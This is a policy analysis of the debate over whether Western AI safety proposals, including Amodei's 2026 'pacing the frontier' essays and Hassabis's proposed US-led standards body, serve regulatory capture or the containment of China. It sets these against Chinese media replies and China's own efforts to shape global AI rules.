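Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis expressed support within about a day. Trump instead blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

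Other Western critics disagreed about whom the plan would help. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he didn't want the industry to police itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that the plan would help China, while Beijing would conclude the opposite. Both readings have some basis, because the plan's second step slows American companies while the chip ban slows Chinese ones.

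### The replies from Beijing

*Global Times* published its editorial on 13 September. The Chinese text, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Aimed at China's AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War playbook"), began by comparing the proposal to a campaign against *neijuan* (内卷), or exhausting and pointless competition. It then accused Amodei of planning to cut off China's supplies first and negotiate a joint slowdown only after the gap had widened. The editorial said the real aim was "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in English by The Straits Times.

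The editorial's description of the sequence is harsh but close to what Amodei proposed. He wanted the chip controls immediately and expected global coordination to be difficult. The claim about monopoly is weaker, since none of the three measures the editorial listed (a ban on chips and equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and protection against model theft) sets a safety standard. The editorial also accepted that rapid progress in AI had brought a risk of losing control, and argued that excluding China would make this risk worse.

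A news report in the same newspaper a day later relied more on the theory of capture. It quoted Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. In Liu's view, a company that persuades people its technology will decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises barriers to entry and increases the company's valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models.

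*Global Times* then supported these views with American ones. It quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, and cited *The Atlantic* as saying that some people saw the essay as a marketing pitch. Palihapitiya and Sacks both invest in technology companies and host a podcast together. *Global Times* told readers about Amodei's commercial interest but not Palihapitiya's.

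On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official response. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported in English that he said fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served nobody's interest. An English reader could easily conclude that Guo was dismissing the dangers of AI, because LeCun and Sacks had used "fear-mongering" to do so.

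The Chinese wording is different. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, Guo was asked about American companies that called China's AI development a threat to the United States, and he criticised people who spread "all kinds of threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事). In that context the phrase most naturally refers to claims that China is the threat. Guo didn't say whether he thought AI itself was dangerous, and he didn't mention regulatory capture.

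### Li Yuhua's feast at Hongmen

Li Yuhua's article of 17 September combined the commercial and national arguments more thoroughly than any of these replies. Li wrote it for a current-affairs account on WeChat, and Huxiu republished it. The title compares the slowdown to the feast at Hongmen, a banquet in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have a guest killed. In Li's reading, the Americans would invite China to join a common slowdown. If China accepted, it would have to follow rules that others had drafted, and if it refused, the Americans would accuse it of irresponsibility.

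Li first asked what each supporter had to gain:

- **Anthropic** had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, and investors were discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion. It could not afford weaker demand for AI, but longer gaps between models would give it more time to earn money from each one. If governments then adopted its safety methods as the standard, Anthropic would become a "referee".
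- **OpenAI** had committed itself to enormous data centres and could not slow down alone without losing customers. Li called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain from restraint but each does better by breaking ranks.
- **Musk** owned a laboratory that was behind, so a slower race would give it time to catch up. He was also renting computing power to Anthropic and wanted more capital for his factories and rockets.
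- **Sacks** spoke for investors who needed new companies to bet on. He asked why laboratories that feared their own models didn't simply slow down, and told them not to pretend that they needed a break from competition law in order to form a "cartel".

The figures are useful, but Li's method would find a selfish motive in almost any position. By that method, Anthropic supports a slowdown because it is ahead, Musk supports one because he is behind, and Sacks opposes one because he invests in start-ups. All of this may be true, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have taken a different position if the danger had been smaller.

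Li's account of Musk also weakens the argument about China. If a slowdown among the leaders lets xAI catch up, it should let Moonshot and DeepSeek catch up too. Li asks whether safety thresholds might entrench the current leaders' advantage. They could do so only if the followers also had to slow down, or if something else held them back, such as a chip ban or an agreement that froze everyone at their current level.

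Two cases give some support to the warning that American industry standards could become the template for an international agreement. The network of safety institutes built its testing guide largely on an American draft, and California made the large laboratories' own voluntary practice compulsory. Negotiators who need a test for dangerous models will probably start with one that already exists, and many of those are American.

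But a US-China agreement would bind China only if China signed it, so China would have far more influence over the text than it has over a Californian law or an OECD principle. Li notes that Amodei compared a limit on AI with the arms limitation talks between Washington and Moscow. Those talks don't support the idea that such agreements simply preserve an American lead. The first agreement, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based long-range missiles, while the United States had 1,054.

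How inspections work would matter more than where the first draft came from. If American evaluators could read Moonshot's training records while no Chinese evaluator could enter Anthropic, Li's fear would be justified. An arrangement with equal access, or with inspectors both governments accept, would be much harder to call a trap.

### From companies to countries

Ng, LeCun and Sacks complained about what large companies do to start-ups and open models. To make this an argument about the United States and China, a writer has to add that the American companies' gain is also America's gain, at China's expense. Li, Liu and Xiao mostly add this claim without defending it.

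The theory of regulatory capture doesn't imply that safety rules favor American companies over Chinese ones. If compliance has a high fixed cost, it hurts small companies everywhere, including those in California. Alibaba and ByteDance are large enough to hire safety teams, and could gain if smaller Chinese competitors can't. A rule that applies only in the United States might protect Anthropic from American start-ups while reducing the country's lead in AI. Sacks holds a similar view.

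A safety rule that American AI companies shape for their own benefit also disadvantages China only if it applies to Chinese companies and costs them more than American ones of similar size, or if the US government uses the American companies' proposals to restrict China.

Rules against open models come closest to meeting the first condition. Because many of the best open models are Chinese, a law requiring safeguards that no user can remove would burden Moonshot heavily and Anthropic hardly at all, regardless of who proposed it or why. Here the complaint about companies and the complaint about countries largely coincide. Amodei denies wanting such a law, so critics would need to show that Anthropic has lobbied for one or supports a bill that would impose the requirement.

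The second condition holds for distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism against distillation while the White House issued a memorandum and both houses of Congress worked on bills. The companies wanted to protect their products and the government wanted to protect the national lead, and the same measures served both. A similar alliance exists on chips, although Nvidia would prefer to sell them.

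There was no such alliance on a slowdown in September, because the president rejected it. The government thought safety rules would help China win, which conflicts with the claim that it is using AI safety to contain China.

Quoting Sacks raises the same difficulty. He knows the industry well and is a good source for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have private reasons to want rules. But he helped write the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, and he opposes heavy regulation partly to keep the United States ahead. If Sacks is right, safety rules weaken America in that contest, so a Chinese writer can't use him to show that the same rules are an American weapon.

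Some Chinese writers avoided this mistake. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), published by Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, quoted Sacks's suspicion of the laboratories but pointed out that Trump was opposing the slowdown in the name of beating China. Its headline means roughly that China gets dragged in whether or not Americans want to slow AI down. That is a fair complaint about American politics, whether or not anyone invented the risks.

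Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, directed his criticism at companies. In a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expected AI to match him at his specialist programming within a year, and imagined a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI while everyone else makes do with weak versions. He wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the technology, and wanted cheap, open models for everyone. Despite distrusting a company that warns about AI, he was worried about AI himself, and said he felt trapped in a "cruel arms race".

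### The November proposals

Amodei's company had already sold shares to the public when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for an American law on 30 November. He still thought pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

Amodei wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government would be able to block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. His most novel idea was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He also wanted to keep the export controls, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he backed to restrain China, including the Chip Security Act.

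Taken together, the September and November proposals pull in different directions:

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely effect on America's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | American frontier companies | Small |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Companies with the most capable models | Narrower, if Chinese companies don't wait |
| Government power to block models | American frontier companies | Narrower, if officials use it often |
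| Ban on chip and equipment sales | Chinese developers and American suppliers | Wider |
| Crackdown on distillation | Mostly Chinese developers | Wider |
| Limits agreed with China | Both countries' leading companies | Depends on whether the limits freeze the gap |

Two other details count against regulatory capture. A company that wants protection usually asks for a single national law that overrides stricter local ones, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei asked for neither. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Someone who argues that regulation raises rivals' costs could reply that 50 sets of state rules would hurt a start-up more than they hurt Anthropic. But a large company with many users and a lot of money is a more attractive target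 for lawsuits than a start-up.

Anthropic also began to follow some of its own advice, adopting a 14-day wait and delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. The later training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought the forecasting model slightly underestimated this. A wait of 60 to 90 days would gain about two months.

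Anthropic's sacrifice was therefore real but small. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day. The capture theory would predict a price rise, but a single morning is weak evidence. The shares had fallen below their original price the week before and may simply have been recovering.

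Lifland, who wanted a much longer slowdown, criticised the plan because he thought the American lead was far too short to allow enough safety work. He argued that Washington should pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. His proposal fits the containment reading poorly, since someone who wanted safety rules mainly to keep China behind would be unlikely to recommend it.

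### Evidence that would separate capture from concern

A list of Anthropic's investors can't show whether the company supports a rule out of self-interest or sincere belief, because both often lead to the same behaviour. Some other kinds of evidence are better for judging this.

One kind of evidence is what people believed before they had anything to sell. Amodei was a lead author of the 2016 paper on AI's technical safety problems, five years before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented the concern for the company's benefit. This doesn't prove that his current remedies are right, and people can come to favor a remedy more when they profit from it.

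The warnings are also more credible when people with different interests agree on them. A Chinese business article, 钛媒体's *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”* (2026) ("Irony: Anthropic asks for regulation and is the first to suffer from it"), argued in June that "marketing" could no longer explain the warnings when a company's rivals and independent researchers were giving them too. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow progress deliberately. The letter, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reprinted in his newsletter, says that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. That is an answer to Sacks's question, and Li made the same point with the prisoner's dilemma. The employees' support is less independent than Hinton's, since many of them own shares in their companies.

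The June article also described a setback for Anthropic. On 10 June Amodei called for binding rules on frontier models. Two days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers, from using the company's newest model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to suspend the service 72 hours after launching it. A company in control of its regulator would presumably have avoided this, so Anthropic evidently had not captured the Commerce Department, though it might still capture a future safety agency.

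Internal documents would be more direct evidence of capture, and strong evidence if they showed that Anthropic's lobbyists had ranked draft clauses by how much each would hurt start-ups or Moonshot. Li reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to a campaign group, Public First Action. These sums show how much Anthropic cares about the outcome. Learning what it wanted would require comparing the drafts it proposed with the ones it opposed.

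If Congress passes such a law, its effects will be easier to observe than anyone's motives. Stigler would have looked at whether new companies still reached the frontier and whether customers paid more. Other useful evidence would include whether officials accepted safety methods besides those of the largest laboratories, and whether the evaluators depended on those laboratories for money or jobs.

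Amodei openly proposes to slow China, so the containment reading needs a separate test. The dispute is about what the United States would do with the extra time. He argues that a wider lead lets American companies be more careful. If export controls set Chinese developers back by six months and American companies then spent six more months on testing, that would support his explanation. If the companies kept going at full speed, the controls would only have widened the American lead. If Beijing accepted limits and inspections on equal terms and Washington still refused to relax the chip ban, safety would be a poor explanation for the ban. If Beijing refused equal terms, it would be harder to blame the impasse on American containment alone.

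## Declared Western aims to write the rules

Amodei runs a company and cannot commit a government to a policy. Chinese authors who want official evidence that the West intends to control the rules can instead quote American presidents, and European and British leaders who hoped to shape the world's AI laws.

Some of these politicians want other countries to follow their example, some want to set standards with allies, and some want to keep China from setting them. Only the last aim directly supports the containment reading, the view that Western AI safety rules serve at least partly to hold back China's development.

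### Obama and the rules of trade

The best-known statements are about trade. In *Remarks by the President in the State of the Union Address* (2015), delivered on 20 January, Barack Obama told Congress that "China wants to write the rules for the world's fastest-growing region". He said this would put American workers and businesses at a disadvantage, and added, "We should write those rules." He was asking Congress for authority to conclude new trade deals, above all the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an agreement among 12 countries that did not include China.

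Obama was blunter in his address a year later, saying, "With TPP, China doesn't set the rules in that region, we do" (Chen and Heng, 2016, *Obama backs TPP so China doesn't 'set the rules'*).

The fullest statement of this aim is Obama's newspaper article *The TPP would let America, not China, lead the way* (May 2016). "America should write the rules. America should call the shots," he wrote, adding that other countries should follow rules set by "America and our partners". The gains he hoped for included limits on subsidised state-owned companies, stronger intellectual property rights, and the end of more than 18,000 taxes that other countries put on American goods.

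Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017. The other 11 countries kept most of the text, presumably because it suited them, but suspended 22 provisions, many of them intellectual property rules that the United States had wanted. These suspensions are better evidence than any speech of how a country gains from drafting the rules.

In 2021, China applied to join the revised agreement. To be admitted, it has to convince every member that it will follow the agreement's rules, which it had no part in writing.

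### Statements about AI

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". She also said that setting the standards would help keep Europe competitive. In December 2023, after negotiators agreed on the law, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she expected it to contribute substantially to global rules. Both were counting on other countries to follow Europe's example.

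**Britain.** In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Four months later, Lu and colleagues in Shanghai complained about a very similar ambition. But in October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak defended inviting China, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers.

**The United States under Biden.** On 24 October 2024 Joe Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He told his government to "take an active role in steering global AI norms and institutions". The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting shared definitions, norms and standards "consistent with United States policy". Biden wanted these to match, as closely as possible, American domestic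 rules, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the OECD's principles and the American-led UN resolution.

This comes very close to what Chinese writers mean by discourse power. The memorandum defines "AI safety" as ways of limiting harm from the misuse, accidents, failures and unintended behaviour of AI models. If other governments adopted that definition, they would not count a cut-off of chip supplies as a safety problem, though China's safety framework lists it as an AI risk.

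The passages on international norms mention "competitors" without naming China, and Biden wanted the strategy to include guidance on engaging with those competitors. He also listed fair access to AI's benefits among his aims. The State Department's deadline for the strategy fell in February 2025, a month after he left office.

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. One of its headings is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The White House also wanted to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world".

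The plan's introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), gives the reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes the administration telling federal agencies to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for its own approach. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted America to set "the technological gold standard worldwide", according to ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*.

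### The Hassabis proposal of 2026

The most prominent proposal for an American-led safety framework in 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, the British executive who runs Google DeepMind from London. At the G7 summit in France that June, he asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community", Brookings reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

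On 14 July Hassabis explained how the body would work in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and a government agency supervises.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain levels on them counts as "frontier-class".
2. Developers of such models voluntarily hand them over for testing up to 30 days before release.
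3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country. A test based on benchmark scores would probably cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the compute thresholds in American state laws probably miss. Moonshot would then have to submit K3 to an American body if it wanted American customers. That body would at first design its tests in consultation with the leading laboratories, most of which are American. Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source developers on the board but proposed no seats for other countries.

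In an essay, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposes an American AI watchdog that he hopes will be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) made the plan sound more international than it was. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* found it unclear why China would heed such a body. Access to American customers might persuade some Chinese companies to do so, but it would give Beijing no reason to adopt the body's tests at home.

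Other executives disagreed about whether to include China. Amodei asked the G7 for a chip trade framework that excluded China, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to agree on testing standards. A month earlier, OpenAI had supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Support for American leadership therefore doesn't by itself show support for excluding China.

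Washington has taken up only part of the idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a July report that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards authority (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Six American companies signed a voluntary pledge with the White House at the end of that month. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The pledge puts no duties on Chinese developers.

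### Which statements support the containment reading

| Speaker and date | Words | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, January 2015 | "We should write those rules" | Keep China from setting trade rules |
| Vestager, April 2021 | "spearheading the development of new global norms" | Lead by example |
| Sunak, June 2023 | "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation" | Lead by example, as host |
| Biden, October 2024 | "steering global AI norms and institutions" | Set standards with allies |
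| Trump administration, July 2025 | "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" | Keep China from setting AI rules |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" | Start with American standards, then seek wider agreement |

Only Obama and the Trump administration openly wanted to keep China from setting rules, and Obama was talking about trade. The Trump administration's Action Plan is about AI, but it fits poorly with the view that the West uses *safety* rules to limit China's influence. In the same passage, the White House complained that international bodies had proposed burdensome regulations, and it wanted fewer rules as well as less Chinese influence.

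Among safety documents, Biden's memorandum contains the sentence that best supports the containment reading. It describes building the means to test AI for risks as essential both to realising the technology's benefits and to "preserving United States AI leadership". Biden evidently expected safety testing to help America stay ahead. The preceding sentences suggest how, by crediting American tests and standards with making new technologies reliable enough for the world to adopt. A country can gain this way without making anyone else's products worse.

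In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The agreement doesn't define what makes an AI model dangerous or set a test for it.

American statements changed considerably between administrations. Biden wanted new norms to match the G7's code of conduct. Nine months later Trump's White House dismissed vague "codes of conduct", which the Atlantic Council took as a jibe at the G7's. The council also thought the Action Plan undermined the search for consensus in the bodies where Washington wanted to counter China. Trump has also changed his position on working with Beijing. In May 2026 he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing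 saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that by 2 October he was rejecting calls for joint work on safety, about a week after he and Xi had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Obama, Biden and Trump all wanted America to lead, but a quotation from one is poor evidence of what another intended.

### How Chinese publications used the statements

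Obama's 2015 address set off what Beijing Review (2015) called a "firestorm of controversy" in the Chinese media. In *Obama's cheap shot at China misguided*, an opinion piece for China Daily, Harner (2015) got two words of the quotation slightly wrong but kept its meaning. Harner also wrote that Obama was referring to the TPP and wanted Congress to help him finish the negotiations.

China Daily's editorial on the 2016 article, *US economic hegemony against world reality* (2016), opened by asking whose trade rules Asian and Pacific countries, "or indeed the entire world", ought to follow. It accurately quoted Obama's sentences about writing the rules and calling the shots, and made clear that the subject was trade. But its opening left out his sentence about "America and our partners", which made it seem that Obama wanted America to decide alone. The mention of the entire world had some basis,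 because Obama had written about leading on global trade.

The Obama quotations therefore kept most of their context in 2015 and 2016, but a Chinese author who uses them today in an argument about AI has to supply more of it. Obama was trying to persuade Congress to approve an unpopular trade agreement, which gave him a reason to play up the rivalry with China, and he left office before anyone had built a large language model. His words are a precedent for how American leaders talk about rules, but they are not evidence of why Biden or Sunak wanted to test AI models.

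In November 2024, Li Xuan of Zhejiang University of Technology and Li Xing of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies wrote *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) for China Daily's think tank. They listed American guidance documents, including a risk profile from the standards agency NIST, and concluded that these domestic efforts fitted "the US' ambitions for global AI governance". But they quoted none of the documents, and a voluntary guide for American companies doesn't show an ambition to govern anyone else.

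Biden had signed his memorandum 12 days before the article appeared. In it, he directed the State Department to seek international norms as consistent as possible with American domestic rules. That instruction would have supplied the link missing from Li and Li's article.

### From a declared aim to a hidden purpose

The hardest part of the argument that AI safety serves Western dominance was showing motive. These statements help by establishing that two American administrations wanted to shape the world's AI rules and thought the United States would benefit.

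But Chinese authors often also want to prove that safety is a pretext, and an open declaration is weak evidence for a hidden purpose. The officials who wrote the heading "Counter Chinese Influence" felt no need to disguise that aim as concern about biological weapons.

Wanting to write the rules doesn't make them unfair. The TPP's limits on state-owned companies would have been harder for China to meet than for New Zealand. Yet Vietnam, which also has many such companies, accepted them in return for better access to foreign markets. Nobody can judge whether Hassabis's tests would be fair, because they don't exist yet.

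China also wants to write the rules. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* pointed out that China published its own global plan three days after the American one, and that both countries were competing to establish the rules for AI. This aim therefore cannot prove bad faith by one government without proving it of the other.

American analysts reason about China much as Chinese analysts reason about America. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argued that a country that sets standards can strengthen its lead and give its companies an edge. They feared the spread of Chinese rules would raise costs for American companies. In Australia, The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* urged democracies to act "before China can write the global AI rulebook". Chinese authors can fairly quote both articles to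 show that the idea is common in the West, but neither article is government policy.

Western governments have also repeatedly invited China to talk. Sunak brought it to Bletchley, and Biden's officials met Chinese ones in Geneva in May 2024, though little came of the Geneva meeting. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

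These invitations are evidence against the claim that the West simply wants to exclude China, but they don't show that China had an equal say, because the host of a meeting usually sets the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the new US-China talks cover cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems but leave out export controls. Washington has good reason to keep those subjects apart, since it doesn't want to trade chips for safety promises. But such an agenda would exclude export controls, the AI risk Beijing complains about most.

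### Exclusion from drafting as a harm in itself

The best Chinese reply, that no single country should set the rules, does not require proof of a hidden purpose. Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei made this argument about global trade in May 2016, when he answered Obama by saying that all countries should discuss the rules (Rampton 2016, Reuters). Li and Li made the same argument about AI, writing that China must not be excluded from establishing global norms.

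On this view, a country left out of the drafting loses something even if the drafters mean well and the rules turn out to be reasonable. The drafters choose the definitions and tests, and they naturally think first of the problems they know. A country that joins later has to ask for changes to a text that others have already agreed on, and probably has to offer something in return.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which Li and Li cite, shows how this works. Nine countries and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024. Li and Li wrote that 57 countries and regions signed that day, but 57 was the number of countries that had negotiated the text. The correct figures suit their argument better. Peru and Uruguay helped to write the treaty, but China did not. Like any other country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the negotiations, China can join only if the existing parties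 unanimously agree to invite it, and it would then have to accept the treaty largely as it stands.

How much this harms China depends on whether the rules apply to it or its companies. The treaty binds only the countries that join, so China can ignore it with few consequences. A test that Moonshot had to pass before selling in the United States would be harder to ignore. But every country decides what it allows on its own market, and few ask foreign governments to help write those rules. The complaint is strongest when a government presents its own rules as global ones. Biden's memorandum and Hassabis's essay both come close to this.

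Li and Li weaken their case by also describing China's absence from the Western coalitions as a sign of its "intention to distance itself" from Western-centred efforts. If China chose to stay away, it has less reason to complain that others shut it out. They may mean that China would gladly help write the rules but won't sign ones that others have finished. That position would be consistent and would explain why China signed the Bletchley declaration, which it had helped to negotiate.

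## China's own effort to write the rules

Years before AI safety reached the diplomatic agenda, Chinese leaders said openly that they wanted to write rules for digital technology. At a Politburo study session in October 2016, Xi Jinping told officials to build China's "international discourse power and rule-making power" (国际话语权和规则制定权) in cyberspace faster.

### Leading, and letting others speak

Recent Chinese texts on AI use a gentler verb, *yinling* (引领), which means to lead or guide. In August 2026 Chen Zhimin, a researcher at Fudan University's base for the study of Xi's thought, put it in the title of a *People's Daily* article that Xinhua republished, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths by which China leads the global governance of AI"). The paths are:

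- **Ideas:** China puts the rights to develop, use and benefit from AI on the world's agenda, alongside the prevention of risks.
- **Institutions:** China supports the new UN bodies on AI, promotes WAICO, and helps countries bring their AI strategies, rules and technical standards into line.
- **Action:** China supplies technology, training and applications, which turn "Chinese propositions" (中国主张) into practical results.

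Neither the article nor the speech by Xi that it explains uses the word *huayuquan*. Chen Zhimin wants developing countries to have more *fayanquan* (发言权), a right to speak, and all countries to take part equally in setting the agenda and making rules. China's role, in Chen's account, is to lead. Of the two meanings of discourse power, developing countries would thus get the right to speak, while China would get something closer to power.

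If an American official had published "Three paths by which America leads the global governance of AI", Chinese commentators would probably have quoted it as proof that the United States wanted to dominate.

*Shaping AI's Future?* (2023), by Jing Cheng and Jinghan Zeng, described China's search for agenda-setting power before China had founded most of the institutions on Chen Zhimin's list. Researchers can now check what some of those institutions have achieved.

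### What China's proposals have changed

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked countries to give development and security equal weight and to build open, fair and effective governance mechanisms. The Initiative was not binding, but Chinese diplomats have continued to use it. China's (2025) contribution to a UN commission on science and technology opened with its text. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

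More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, compared with more than 120 for the American resolution that March. A government gives up very little by co-sponsoring a non-binding text, so these numbers are better evidence that few countries objected to China's proposal than that many wanted China to lead.

The resolution had some practical results. China and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai within two months, with participants from nearly 40 countries. China also formed a Group of Friends for cooperation on AI skills, with Zambia as co-chair. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, credits this group with proposing the resolution. But China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in a speech quoted in *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) that China formed the group after the resolution.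 The group therefore cannot explain how China won the vote.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good that benefits mankind". Basu counts 13 points in the plan, including ones on safety, infrastructure and data standards, and notes that China called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The clearest result so far is WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the same conference.

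China shares its influence over technical standards with several other countries. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up their joint committee on AI in 2017. An American body provides the secretariat, but the committee held its first meeting in Beijing, and its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. In 2024 China's industry ministry and three other government bodies set a target of helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. The target counts only participation, so China could reach it without any committee choosing a Chinese draft over a rival one.

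In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to develop their own. If the ITU approves a Chinese company's draft, a foreign government's purchasing rules may then already fit that company's product.

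China also has a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work around the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who studied it for the Carnegie Endowment that year, thought its main role was to represent China in international discussions. Britain's institute, by contrast, was already testing companies' models. The association gives foreign officials a Chinese partner to talk to, but it has not brought China into the ten-member network of institutes.

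### Chinese speeches on AI at the United Nations

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, studied how Chinese diplomats talk about AI. They collected 794 Chinese-language speeches from 2024 and 2025, all published on the website of China's UN mission. Using text-analysis software, they labelled passages by theme and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as another theme.

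They labelled 8,451 passages, 322 of them about AI, and found 412 overlaps between AI and other themes. The table compares those overlaps with how often the diplomats raised each theme overall, as a share of all non-AI labels.

| Theme | Share of all other labels | Share of overlaps with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34% | 40% |
| Society | 24% | 9% |
| Security | 24% | 13% |
| Governance | 8% | 29% |
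| Economy | 8% | 7% |
| Hegemony and the West | 3% | 2% |

China does present AI mainly as a means of development, as Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło emphasise, but Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject, so its 40 per cent share is only a little above the usual level. Governance stands out much more. Its share of the overlaps with AI is nearly four times its share of the other labels. Chinese diplomats evidently see AI as a field that still needs rules, which fits Zhang Zhizhou's old advice to concentrate on fields where the rules are immature.

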